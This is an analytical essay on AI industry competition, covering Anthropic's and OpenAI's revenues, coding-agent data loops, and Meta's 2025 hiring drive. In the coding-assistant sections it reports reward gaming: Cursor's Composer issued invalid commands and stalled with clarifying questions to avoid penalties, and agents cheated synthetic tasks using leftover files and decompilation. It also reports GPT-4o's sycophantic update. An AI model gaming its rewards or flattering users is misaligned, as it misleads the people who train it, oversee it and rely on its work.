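Investors have also become more cautious. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, reports that OpenAI has given investors more time to complete a $20 billion round that it had already scaled back, and that it has no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. A source told Fortune that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would cover about three years at the $40 billion burn it forecasts for 2027. But in July, OpenAI planned to burn $278 billion from 2026 to the end of 2030. Subtracting this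 year's $45 billion leaves about $233 billion, so it would still need to raise roughly $100 billion more.

OpenAI forecasts $105 billion of revenue in 2027, three times the 2026 figure. If it burned $40 billion of cash that year, customers would pay for about 72% of its spending, and the company would be much closer to the flywheel that Friar describes. The run rate didn't grow in October and November, but to meet the forecast it would have to grow by about 12% every month, from $50 billion to nearly $190 billion at the end of the year.

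## Anthropic: overtaking from behind on product revenue

In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on Anthropic's fundraising documents. The company wanted up to $5 billion over two years, partly to build a model ten times as capable as the best then available. It predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and Anthropic's revenue for all of 2023 was $41 million, according to Parekh's analysis of its prospectus.

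The prediction has held up poorly among the leading companies, which have repeatedly overtaken one another since late 2025. Anthropic is itself a counterexample, because it caught up with a company that started with better models, far more users and about ten times the revenue.

The prediction fits companies outside the top three better. You and Bye note that every other dedicated model developer, including France's Mistral and the Chinese laboratories, had a run rate below $1 billion when last reported. Run rate measures sales, though, and several of these developers give their models away.

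### From a tenth of OpenAI's revenue to more than all of it

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results on 2 November. OpenAI's figures for the same periods come from its audited accounts and its reports to investors.

| | Anthropic's revenue | OpenAI's revenue | Anthropic's revenue per $1 of OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.4bn | $3.7bn | $0.10 |
| 2025 | $4.6bn | $13.1bn | $0.35 |
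| Q1 2026 | $4.7bn | $5.7bn | $0.83 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6bn | $6.7bn | $1.72 |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0bn | $10.0bn | $1.70 |

OpenAI's tenfold revenue lead over Anthropic in 2024 fell below threefold in 2025 and had reversed by the second quarter of 2026. If the revenue loop had a gain above 1, the lead should have grown.

OpenAI also spent roughly two and a half times as much as Anthropic on research compute in 2025, going by Microsoft's charges to OpenAI and Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compute, because OpenAI spread its budget over more products, including a chatbot for hundreds of millions of people. Still, Anthropic built the coding agent that businesses preferred on a much smaller budget.

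Forecasts based on past growth had Anthropic catching up with OpenAI later than it did. Epoch AI fitted trends of about tenfold growth a year for Anthropic and 3.4-fold for OpenAI, and projected that the two would cross around August 2026. It also found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had slowed to sevenfold a year since July 2025, which would have delayed the crossing until December. Instead, Anthropic's growth sped up. You and Bye report that its run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than tripled in the next three months. The two companies' combined run rate was then about $55 billion, so they must have been roughly level by the end of March.

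### The crossover on one accounting basis

Anthropic books its cloud sales gross, while OpenAI books some of its own net. Putting both companies on the same basis changes the size of Anthropic's lead but not the quarter in which it passed OpenAI.

One method deducts the cloud providers' cuts from Anthropic's revenue, which lowers it by at most 10%. The other adds the partners' share to OpenAI's revenue, which raises it by about 40%, judging by the $50 billion and $70 billion run rates reported in the autumn. The table uses the 10% deduction for Anthropic and assumes that the 40% increase for OpenAI also held in earlier quarters, which is uncertain.

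| | Anthropic, after cloud providers' cuts | OpenAI, as reported | Anthropic, as reported | OpenAI, with partner sales in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2026 | $4.3bn | $5.7bn | $4.7bn | $8.0bn |
| Q2 2026 | $10.4bn | $6.7bn | $11.6bn | $9.4bn |
| Q3 2026 | $15.3bn | $10.0bn | $17.0bn | $14.0bn |

Anthropic passed OpenAI in revenue in the second quarter, whether or not the cloud providers' cuts are subtracted. In the third quarter, its lead was about 50% with the cuts subtracted but only about 20% when both companies count the full price.

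The full price customers pay is the better guide to which models they choose, and the two companies are close on that measure. But OpenAI gives up a much larger share of its sales through partners, so it has less money left for chips from a similar amount of customer spending.

### Why coding agents brought in so much money

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, went on general sale in mid-2025. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts Claude Code's annualised revenue at $1 billion within six months and more than $2.5 billion by February 2026. You and Bye suggest that coding agents passed a critical threshold around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model in late 2025, much as ChatGPT had made chatbots useful to a mass market three years earlier.

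Agents use far more computing than chatbots. A chatbot may answer a question in one step, but an agent fixing a bug may read dozens of files, write a change, run the tests, find that one fails and try again. Each step uses tokens, the units of text that developers charge for. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from token use and a smaller part from subscriptions. A customer who hands over more work therefore pays more immediately, without signing a new contract.

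The Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*, relaying CNBC, attributes Anthropic's growth in 2026 largely to Claude Code. But at the end of 2025, Claude Code made up only about a ninth of the company's revenue run rate. Other companies were also paying to use Anthropic's models in their own coding products, so Claude Code sales alone understate how much Anthropic earned from programming.

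The number of business customers spending more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900 in the year to September 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, calculates that these customers brought in 74% of revenue over the previous twelve months. That comes to about $2.2 million each.

By July, Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) were calling Anthropic the clear winner in making money from AI models, with an opportunity that was "theirs to lose" (*Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*). But Anthropic's growth in the third quarter was its weakest in more than a year.

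### What paid for the compute

Until the end of 2025, investors paid for much of Anthropic's compute. By Parekh's calculation, Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and still spent about $1.45 in the fourth. Epoch AI's estimates for the year put compute spending at $6.8 billion, about 60% of it for research and 40% for serving customers, against $4.6 billion of revenue. Even if all of that revenue had gone to compute, it would have covered only about two-thirds of the spending. Anthropic therefore relied on outside capital to build the models with which it overtook OpenAI, as OpenAI had for its own models.

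In 2026 customers began to fund Anthropic's operations. Compute for research and inference cost 48 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter, leaving about $6 billion for staff, sales and everything else. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million that quarter, its only one in seven quarters. Over the first half of the year, its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, and it spent only $482 million on equipment.

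Financing also brought Anthropic $110.8 billion in the first half of 2026, which it did not need straight away. By the end of June the company had raised $141.1 billion in total and still held $131.7 billion, which Mowshowitz takes to mean that it has spent very little of its investors' money. The cash may still have helped it get compute, because a supplier that builds data centres for a customer wants to know that the customer can pay.

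Anthropic then made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, for which it gave two reasons (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts, and it recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations.

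The charity charge alone is larger than the loss, but the cost of compute matters more for the revenue loop. Anthropic did not disclose how much extra it paid for short-term compute. If short-term compute costs 50% more than long-term compute, the premium was about $1.7 billion for the quarter. The adjusted operating margin, excluding share-based pay and the charity charges, fell from 19% to 15% (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion, but adjusted profit rose by only a few hundred million dollars.

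A shortage of chips therefore weakens the first step of the loop. When revenue grows faster than a company planned, it can buy compute immediately at a high price or order cheaper capacity that arrives much later. Anthropic is doing both. Nolan reports that the company expects Anthropic Direct, its own dedicated infrastructure, to replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity over time. Until then, part of any additional revenue goes to suppliers with spare chips.

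### The listing and the bills it has to cover

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November. Anthropic (2026) reports that it received about $91.6 billion from the public offering. Seven suppliers, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD, bought another $26.0 billion of shares in a private sale. The total of $117.6 billion is about three times Anthropic's total revenue from the start of 2023 to September 2026.

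The money from Anthropic's IPO arrived too late to explain how it overtook OpenAI. Anthropic will invest in the infrastructure to train its models, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). In August, Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) suggested that listing before OpenAI could give Anthropic an advantage in competing for capital and computing capacity. OpenAI has since indicated that it will probably list in 2027, so the advantage may last only a few quarters.

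Anthropic's compute commitments are far larger than the sum it raised. By the November filing it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. MarketWatch reports when the payments fall due:

- $69.8 billion by the end of September 2027
- $447.5 billion before the end of 2030, including that first amount
- the rest by 2045

The first year's payments are slightly more than the $68 billion that Anthropic would take in if it repeated its third quarter four times. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives two paths for the coming year's revenue. If the third quarter's slowdown continues, revenue will be about $82 billion, and the payments will equal 85% of it. At the slowest growth rate that Cape Fear measured from the prospectus, revenue will reach $193 billion, and the payments will equal 36% of it. Some of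 the payments are for equipment that will last for years, so those will reduce profit more gradually than cash.

Anthropic can withstand the slower path for some time. It had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and the listing brings that to about $264 billion before fees. This would cover the first year's payments nearly four times over, but only about 59% of what falls due by 2030. Customers or new investors will have to supply the rest, as well as money for staff and any extra compute. Tully adds that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of a group of contracts worth $630 billion.

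Investors also reacted to the slower quarter. Cape Fear Advisors relays press reports that in August Anthropic could seek a valuation of at least $2 trillion, but that by mid-October the figure under discussion was $1.5 trillion and some investors were disappointed by the slowdown. The shares were eventually sold at that valuation. Technology shares were also falling that autumn, so the slowdown accounts for only part of the change. Still, a few months of weaker models can reduce a company's sales and make it more expensive to raise money.

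### A quarter in which the rivals improved

More than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models it released in the previous six months. Cape Fear Advisors and Azhar (2026) both take this figure from the prospectus. In *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, Azhar concludes that new models seem to be the key to growth.

The same figure roughly shows how quickly a model loses its value. All $4.7 billion of Anthropic's first-quarter revenue came from models released before April. In the third quarter, those models earned less than a fifth of the company's $17.0 billion revenue, or under $3.4 billion. That was a drop of more than a quarter, while the company's total revenue more than tripled.

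Customers might have kept paying for Anthropic's older models if nothing better had appeared. Many probably moved to its newer models because Anthropic offered them an upgrade, but some would have switched to a rival if it had offered a better one.

Growth fell from 144% to 47% in the third quarter. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is nearing saturation. Mowshowitz instead blames weaker models. Users disliked three successive versions of Opus, and some customers objected to the data-retention terms of the more powerful Fable.

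OpenAI's results favour the second explanation:

| Increase in quarterly revenue | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's share of the combined increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2026 | $6.8bn | $1.0bn | 87% |
| Q3 2026 | $5.4bn | $3.3bn | 62% |

The combined increase grew from $7.8 billion to $8.7 billion, so customers weren't running out of uses for AI. More of their new spending went to OpenAI after its July releases and price cut.

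Anthropic's prices also fell. Nolan reports that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts cost it about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters. If customers had used the same amount at the old prices, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%. Lower prices therefore explain little of the slowdown directly, but a company that has to cut prices to keep customers has less money for research.

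Anthropic still collected most of the new spending in a bad quarter. Its revenue was 1.72 times OpenAI's in the second quarter and 1.70 times in the third, so its relative lead barely changed. That would fit a loop gain of about 1, but a single quarter isn't enough to separate the loop's effect from the effects of new models, price cuts and the summer holidays.

### Customers who buy from more than one supplier

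Customers that Anthropic had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much in September, a net revenue retention of about 900%, according to Rijo. Total revenue grew about twelvefold over the same period, so if the measure covers all customers, roughly 70% of revenue came from this group.

A company can spend nine times as much with Anthropic and also start paying OpenAI, so higher spending doesn't necessarily show loyalty. Most of the evidence on how businesses divide their spending comes from surveys, and venture firms with a stake in one of the companies ran several of them.

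Menlo Ventures, a major investor in Anthropic, found in mid-2025 that only 11% of the businesses it surveyed had changed supplier in the past year, while two-thirds had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Yet by Menlo's estimate, OpenAI's share of business use had fallen from 50% to 25% since 2023, and Anthropic's had risen from 12% to 32%. Both findings can be true in a fast-growing market. A business that keeps its old OpenAI contract and gives its new coding work to Anthropic doesn't count as having changed supplier, even though most of its future spending has moved.

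Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 chief information officers in 2025 and found that 37% of their companies used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. The respondents also expected switching models to get harder as they built agents around particular ones, because instructions and safeguards tuned for one model may not work with another.

Ramp issues corporate cards and pays invoices, so it can see what its customers spend. In early 2026 most customers that paid Anthropic also paid OpenAI, and in the spring the number paying Anthropic passed the number paying OpenAI. Ramp's customers are American and include many technology companies, and its records omit much of what businesses buy through cloud marketplaces, a major channel for Anthropic.

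PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, argues that a lead on benchmarks fades within 6 to 12 months but that switching costs last. It puts Anthropic's share of business spending on AI coding at 54%. Menlo published the same figure in December 2025, so PitchBook's may not be independent evidence. Anthropic lost part of its share of new spending within months in the third quarter, which counts against PitchBook's argument.

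Large customers have the most bargaining power. Sacra's figures imply that the five biggest accounted for about 21% of third-quarter revenue, or $3.6 billion. Any of them could test a rival's model on its own work and ask Anthropic to match the price. Their share was about 25% over the first nine months as a whole, so Anthropic's dependence on them is falling.

### Does revenue now fund the lead?

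Revenue may entrench Anthropic's lead because customers covered its research in the first half of 2026, whereas in 2025 it needed investors to do so. It can now afford several large experiments at once and can order long-term compute at lower prices. With cheaper compute, it could match its rivals' prices and still make money even when its models are no better than theirs. Anthropic also remained the company with the most revenue through a quarter when its models were unpopular.

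The argument that Anthropic has to win its lead again with each model rests on how quickly its sales respond to model quality. Within six months, customers had replaced most of the models they were paying for. OpenAI recovered from a poor first half with one set of releases and a price cut, which its investors paid for. Google can keep competing without AI revenue or new investors.

The second argument is stronger so far. Revenue lets Anthropic keep competing, but its main rivals can also afford to, and its revenue lead over OpenAI stopped growing as soon as OpenAI's models improved. A bigger budget would help Anthropic more if it reliably made each new model better than the competition, but Anthropic's success in 2025 with the smaller budget suggests that it doesn't.

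If investors stopped funding companies that lose money, Anthropic could keep buying compute after OpenAI had to cut back, though it would still have to compete with Google. OpenAI still relies on investors, while Anthropic's operations generated cash in the first half of the year and it has just raised $117.6 billion.

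## Coding assistants: does use improve the model?

Revenue from Anthropic's coding agent helped the company overtake OpenAI. Programmers also use the agent all day, and their reactions could improve the next model. If such a data loop works for any use of language models, it should work for coding, because programmers accept or ignore each suggested line, and the program then runs or fails.

### How use could reach the model

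Use can improve a model in several ways:

- Users' reactions can serve as rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a score and shifts towards whatever scores well. The score can be a thumbs-up, an accepted suggestion, or the fact that a programmer kept an edit.
- Transcripts can serve as training text, because they show how programmers and agents work through a problem.
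- Engineers can turn a task on which the model failed into a repeatable test, then use it for training or for comparing versions.
- Logs show which jobs customers bring, so the developer knows what the model should practise.

A large user base probably helps most with rewards and transcripts and less with tests, since even a few thousand busy customers produce plenty of failures to turn into tests.

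### Cursor's autocomplete

Cursor is a code editor with AI built in. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer presses Tab to accept. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explained in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trains this model on how users respond to its suggestions.

Suppose Cursor wants to show a suggestion only if the user is at least 25% likely to accept it. It can give the model 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, subtract 0.25 for a rejected one and give zero for making no suggestion. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 points on average, so the model learns to show it. One with a 10% chance loses 0.15 on average, so the model learns to hold it back. Cursor's real formula also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for follow-up edits elsewhere in the code.

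The method needs reactions to the current version of the model, because reactions to an older version don't reliably show how to improve the new one. Cursor therefore releases a version, collects the reactions, trains on them and releases the next. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours, and Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so about 25 to 33 million arrive in each round.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so they accepted about as many suggestions per request as before. If they had previously accepted 30 out of every 100, the number they rejected would have fallen from 70 to about 49. Programmers would notice the difference, but the model mostly learned when not to make a suggestion, so the result isn't evidence that it writes better code.

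A rival could get part of this benefit more cheaply. In 2022, GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, already used a small separate model to hide suggestions that scored below 15%. That model used only 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion.

### From suggestions to agents

Cursor extended the method in March 2026 to Composer, the model behind its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version every five hours, each trained on user reactions drawn from billions of tokens of use. In tests on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster.

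These gains are small partly because the signal is noisy, so each update needs a large batch of interactions. Composer also learned to increase its reward without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding examples that contained an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail, which avoided the penalty. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it lost no points for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed both problems.

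Agents that work for hours will give Cursor fewer user reactions to learn from, but each reaction should be more informative because the user will be judging a finished piece of work.

Cursor made much larger gains by other means. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and trained it further on code and then on tasks in simulated copies of Cursor's product. On CursorBench, the company's own benchmark, the score rose from 36.0% to 61.3%. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 58.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 63.9%. Cursor came this close to the leaders without a base model of its own. Knowledge of its users still helped, because Cursor chose the training tasks to match their most common requests.

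The improvement was smaller on public tests. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, Composer 2 scored 61.7%, while Kimi scored 47.3% when Cursor measured it and 50.8% when Moonshot did. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of bug fixes in several programming languages, Composer 2 scored 73.7%, while Kimi scored 65.1% or 73.0% depending on who measured it. Cursor argues that public tests are a poor match for real work. The median CursorBench task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the SWE-bench tests, and comes with a much shorter description. That is a fair point, but Cursor built CursorBench from its own engineers' sessions, so a model trained for Cursor's product should do especially well on it.

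Cursor used far more user data for its next large model, Grok 4.5. It released the model with SpaceX, whose AI unit had been working with Cursor since April. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor a month later, on 14 August (Cursor, 2026). Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says that the training included "trillions of tokens of Cursor data" recording how developers and agents work. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI claimed the model beat some OpenAI and Anthropic models, but not their largest and latest. The training data also accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's code, which gave Grok 4.5 an unfair advantage on CursorBench.

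Grok 4.7 followed in the autumn. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* compares it with rival models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which Fable 5.2 has since replaced:

| | Grok 4.7 | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 (software) | 46.3% | 51.8% | 41.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (long command-line tasks) | 37.6% | 57.9% | 37.3% |
| DeepSWE (software) | 71.0% | 70.0% | 72.7% |
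| EEBench (electrical engineering) | 64.0% | 56.4% | 39.4% |
| Harvey benchmark (legal work) | 19.6% | 6.7% | 2.5% |

Grok 4.7's clearest leads over Fable 5.1 are in electrical engineering and law, not in software tasks, where a decisive advantage from SpaceX's records of coding work should show most clearly. The table can't isolate the effect of those records, because the models also differ in size, compute and training methods, and Grok might have done worse without them.

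### When ratings made ChatGPT worse

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users tend to rate agreeable answers highly, and OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

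OpenAI's usual checks missed the problem. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began to withdraw it three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Ratings were one cause, but OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. A larger user base would not have helped, because more ratings only give a more precise measure of what users like at that moment. Coding agents are less exposed to this problem, because a program can visibly fail even if the user rates it well. But a programmer may still accept code with a security flaw that nobody notices for months.

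### Experiments on real conversations

Outside researchers have used public collections of chats to test training on user feedback. One collection, WildChat, came from people who used OpenAI's models for free in exchange for sharing their conversations.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, 2026) trained four small models on 14,000 such conversations. They showed a model the user's next message, such as a complaint that the answer should have been only yes or no, and measured how much less likely each word of the original answer became. Training then made the model less likely to use the words whose probability had dropped.

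The gains for Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, were modest. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares chat answers, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Its score for following instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%, and its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 62.5% to 63.3%. A smaller Qwen model gained 8 points on AlpacaEval but lost about 1 point on hard maths and coding prompts. Some improvement therefore carried over to general ability, but most of it was in style and following instructions. The conversations had been with OpenAI's models, so data from one company's users can help another company's model.

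*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports less encouraging results. Using chats from a site where people compare models, the researchers rewarded answers that users praised and penalised answers that users criticised. The open model Vicuna did no better on an easy benchmark, and its score on WildBench, a harder one, fell from 26.0 to 21.3. Mistral, another model, improved with some of the data. Training on fresh answers from a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, worked more reliably. It raised Mistral's WildBench score from −19 to 49, even though the researchers picked the prompts at random and ignored users' reactions. Adding the content of users' complaints usually helped on the easy benchmark but lowered scores on WildBench.

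Liu and colleagues also found that some of the praise came from people who had persuaded a model to break its safety rules. A developer that rewards its model for praise without checking what the praise was for would train the model to comply with such requests.

Two other studies found evidence for the data loop. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues found that training on conversations derived from WildChat outperformed strong alternative methods at personalisation and instruction following. *WildReward* (2026) used real conversations to train a reward model, which scores other models' answers, and found that data from more users made it stronger. A data network effect requires this pattern, but the study doesn't show whether the gain continues from millions of users to hundreds of millions. In search, the benefit of extra clicks levelled off quickly.

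Repeated training may also undo early gains. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) updated very small models every night for up to a year on tasks with simulated users. Models that judged their own work improved and then got worse. In a customer-service test where the user couldn't see whether the agent had completed the task, 80% of one system's training examples were failures for which the customer had thanked it. Learning from users kept working only when the system kept failures out of the training data and users could see the outcome. Programmers can often see the outcome, which is a reason to expect better results in coding.

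### Whose data a developer can use

The most valuable usage data may never be used for training, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on business customers' data by default. OpenAI trains on ordinary ChatGPT users' conversations unless they opt out. Anthropic generally did not train on consumer chats until August 2025, when it began asking people on its free and individual paid plans for permission to train on their chats and coding sessions. It keeps their data for up to five years if they agree and for 30 days if they refuse.

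Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from large businesses, so the company could lead in sales without leading in usable data. Much of Cursor's product ran on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but Cursor could see which edits programmers kept. The company that owns the editor may learn more than the company that supplies the model, which gives AI developers a reason to sell their own coding tools.

Customers also object to companies storing their data for purposes other than training. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it required that all traffic be kept for 30 days to detect misuse. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that the rule overrode existing agreements to keep no data, although Anthropic did not use the data for training. Anthropic promised to delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases and to log each time an employee viewed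 it, but many businesses still declined to use the model. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic discusses the problem in its prospectus.

Anthropic then gave way on data retention. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 without retention until the company introduces a system that keeps the records in storage the customer controls. If businesses turned down a leading model over 30 days of storage, they would probably object even more strongly to AI companies training on their code.

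SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of Cursor has made trust a more pressing question. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that engineers noticed a possible problem in the weeks before SpaceX launched its Grok Bot agent in August. An investigation doesn't establish that any confidential data reached SpaceX, but the suspicion alone could make customers more careful. OpenAI also decided to end its contract to supply Cursor after the purchase, according to The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor*. That gives programmers who prefer OpenAI's models a reason to leave, and Cursor would lose their data and subscriptions if they did.

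### How a firm with few users can keep up

A developer can pay people for data it can't get from users. Companies such as Surge AI and Mercor recruit programmers, doctors and lawyers to write model answers, design tasks and grade a model's work. Mercor said in October 2025 that it was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. That is about $550 million a year across all its clients, or 8% of Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. Expert data is expensive for a start-up, but a well-funded rival can afford it.

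A developer can also generate coding tasks automatically. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one method, in which an agent deletes a feature from a working program with many tests. The model must then rebuild the feature, and the original tests check its work. This method involves no users, and any developer can apply it to public code.

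These tasks also give the model ways to cheat. In one case it used a leftover file in the project to work out what the deleted code had looked like. In another, it reconstructed part of a program by decompiling it. Cursor uses other agents to catch such shortcuts.

Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi model as its predecessor, yet it came close to the leaders in an outside comparison. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 trailed OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting but beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 at lower settings. An average task cost $0.44 in Composer's fast mode, compared with $4.14 for Claude Code running Opus 4.7 at its maximum setting.

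For Grok 4.5, engineers specified a problem and how to verify a solution, and large groups of agents then built and tested the simulated environment. Cursor says that some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. This method makes user data easier to replace, but it favors whoever has the best agents and the most compute to run them.

It's still much easier to simulate a computer than a person, which Jackson, Trapani and colleagues give as the main reason to train on live use. A simulated programmer won't be vague, impatient or inconsistent in quite the way a real one is. User data may therefore matter most for making an agent pleasant and predictable to work with, and a firm with few users would find that hardest to copy.

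### How much the data is worth

The published results may understate how much a coding assistant's use improves its model. Cursor's live tests cover one method on one version of Composer, and the gains from frequent updates could add up. The tests also don't measure the value of transcripts as training text or of knowing what customers want. SpaceX paid $60 billion for Cursor, but the price covered its customers, revenue and staff as well as its usage data.

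A sceptic would say that the measured gains are a few percent and mostly make one product more agreeable to use. By a rough calculation, gains that small add little to a lead. Suppose all of Cursor's live data makes its agent 2.3% better, which is roughly the improvement in how often users kept its edits, and a rival with a tenth of the users gains nothing from its own data. Having ten times as many users then gives Cursor a 2.3% advantage, or about 0.01% for each extra 1% of users. In the hypothetical revenue loop with a gain of 0.8, data would have to add 0.05% for each extra 1% of users to stop a lead from fading.

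The sceptical reading fits the current evidence better, because Cursor's largest measured improvements came from a better base model, more compute and simulated practice. Its plan to tailor Composer to individual organisations could still make customers slower to leave, but it wouldn't give Cursor a better model for everyone else.

A developer could settle much of this question by training the same base model twice with equal compute, once with user data and once with an equally expensive mix of expert and synthetic tasks, then publishing both versions' scores on tests it didn't write. Repeating the run with 1%, 10% and all of the user data would show where the benefit levels off, and testing the next generation of the model would show whether the benefit lasts. The developer would also have to disclose how much of its customers' usage data it is allowed to train on, because the number of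 users alone is a poor measure of how much data it has.

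## Meta's 2025 hiring campaign: whether top researchers follow the leader

A company that can't get a leader's usage data can still hire the people who trained the leader's models. If the talent loop is strong, hiring them should be hard, because the best researchers will want to work where the best models are. Meta tried this in 2025, when its models were behind but it had more money for hiring than almost any other company.

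### Starting again after Llama 4

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 to a lukewarm reception. It had also lost its lead in open-weight models to DeepSeek, and *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025) calls that loss the real wake-up call. In April, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, asked Alexandr Wang, who ran the data-labelling company Scale AI, for advice. Wang replied that Meta needed a small group of exceptional researchers more than a large staff, and should be willing to start from scratch (Witman, 2026, *A 44-minute call and a memo*).

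In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, and Wang became Meta's chief AI officer. At the end of the month, Fortune (2025) reported that Zuckerberg had put all of Meta's AI work into Meta Superintelligence Labs, a new organisation under Wang. By then Meta had hired two executives and 14 researchers, mostly from OpenAI, according to Palazzolo and Huang in *What Zuckerberg's New AI Team is Good At*. Fortune named four of the OpenAI researchers, including Jiahui Yu, who had led OpenAI's perception team, and Shengjia Zhao, who soon became the new lab's chief scientist. Other hires came from Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

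### What Meta offered, and who refused

*Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports offers of up to hundreds of millions of dollars, but the details are in dispute. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that only a few senior hires had terms on that scale and that the money was not all a signing bonus. Lucas Beyer, who moved from OpenAI's Zurich office with two colleagues, called the story "fake news". The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, a package worth up to $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta called that description "inaccurate and ridiculous". Some of the disagreement is probably about definitions, because such packages are mostly shares, whose value depends on Meta's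 future share price.

Zuckerberg defended the offers, The Information reports, by arguing that even very high pay is small next to the cost of data centres. Paying 50 researchers $50 million a year each would cost $2.5 billion, less than 2% of the $130 billion to $145 billion that Meta expects to invest in 2026. If one researcher's ideas made that investment 0.1% more productive, those ideas would be worth about $138 million. By this logic, the companies with the most compute can justify the highest pay, whether or not their models are the best.

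Many people still refused Meta's offers. Wired reported that Meta approached more than a dozen of the roughly 50 staff at Thinking Machines and that nobody had accepted by late July, though Meta disputed parts of the account. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, would not sell Meta his start-up, Safe Superintelligence, so Meta hired its chief executive, Daniel Gross. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, declined to match Meta's offers. OODA Loop reports that he thought matching them would be unfair to equally talented colleagues who had not received an offer.

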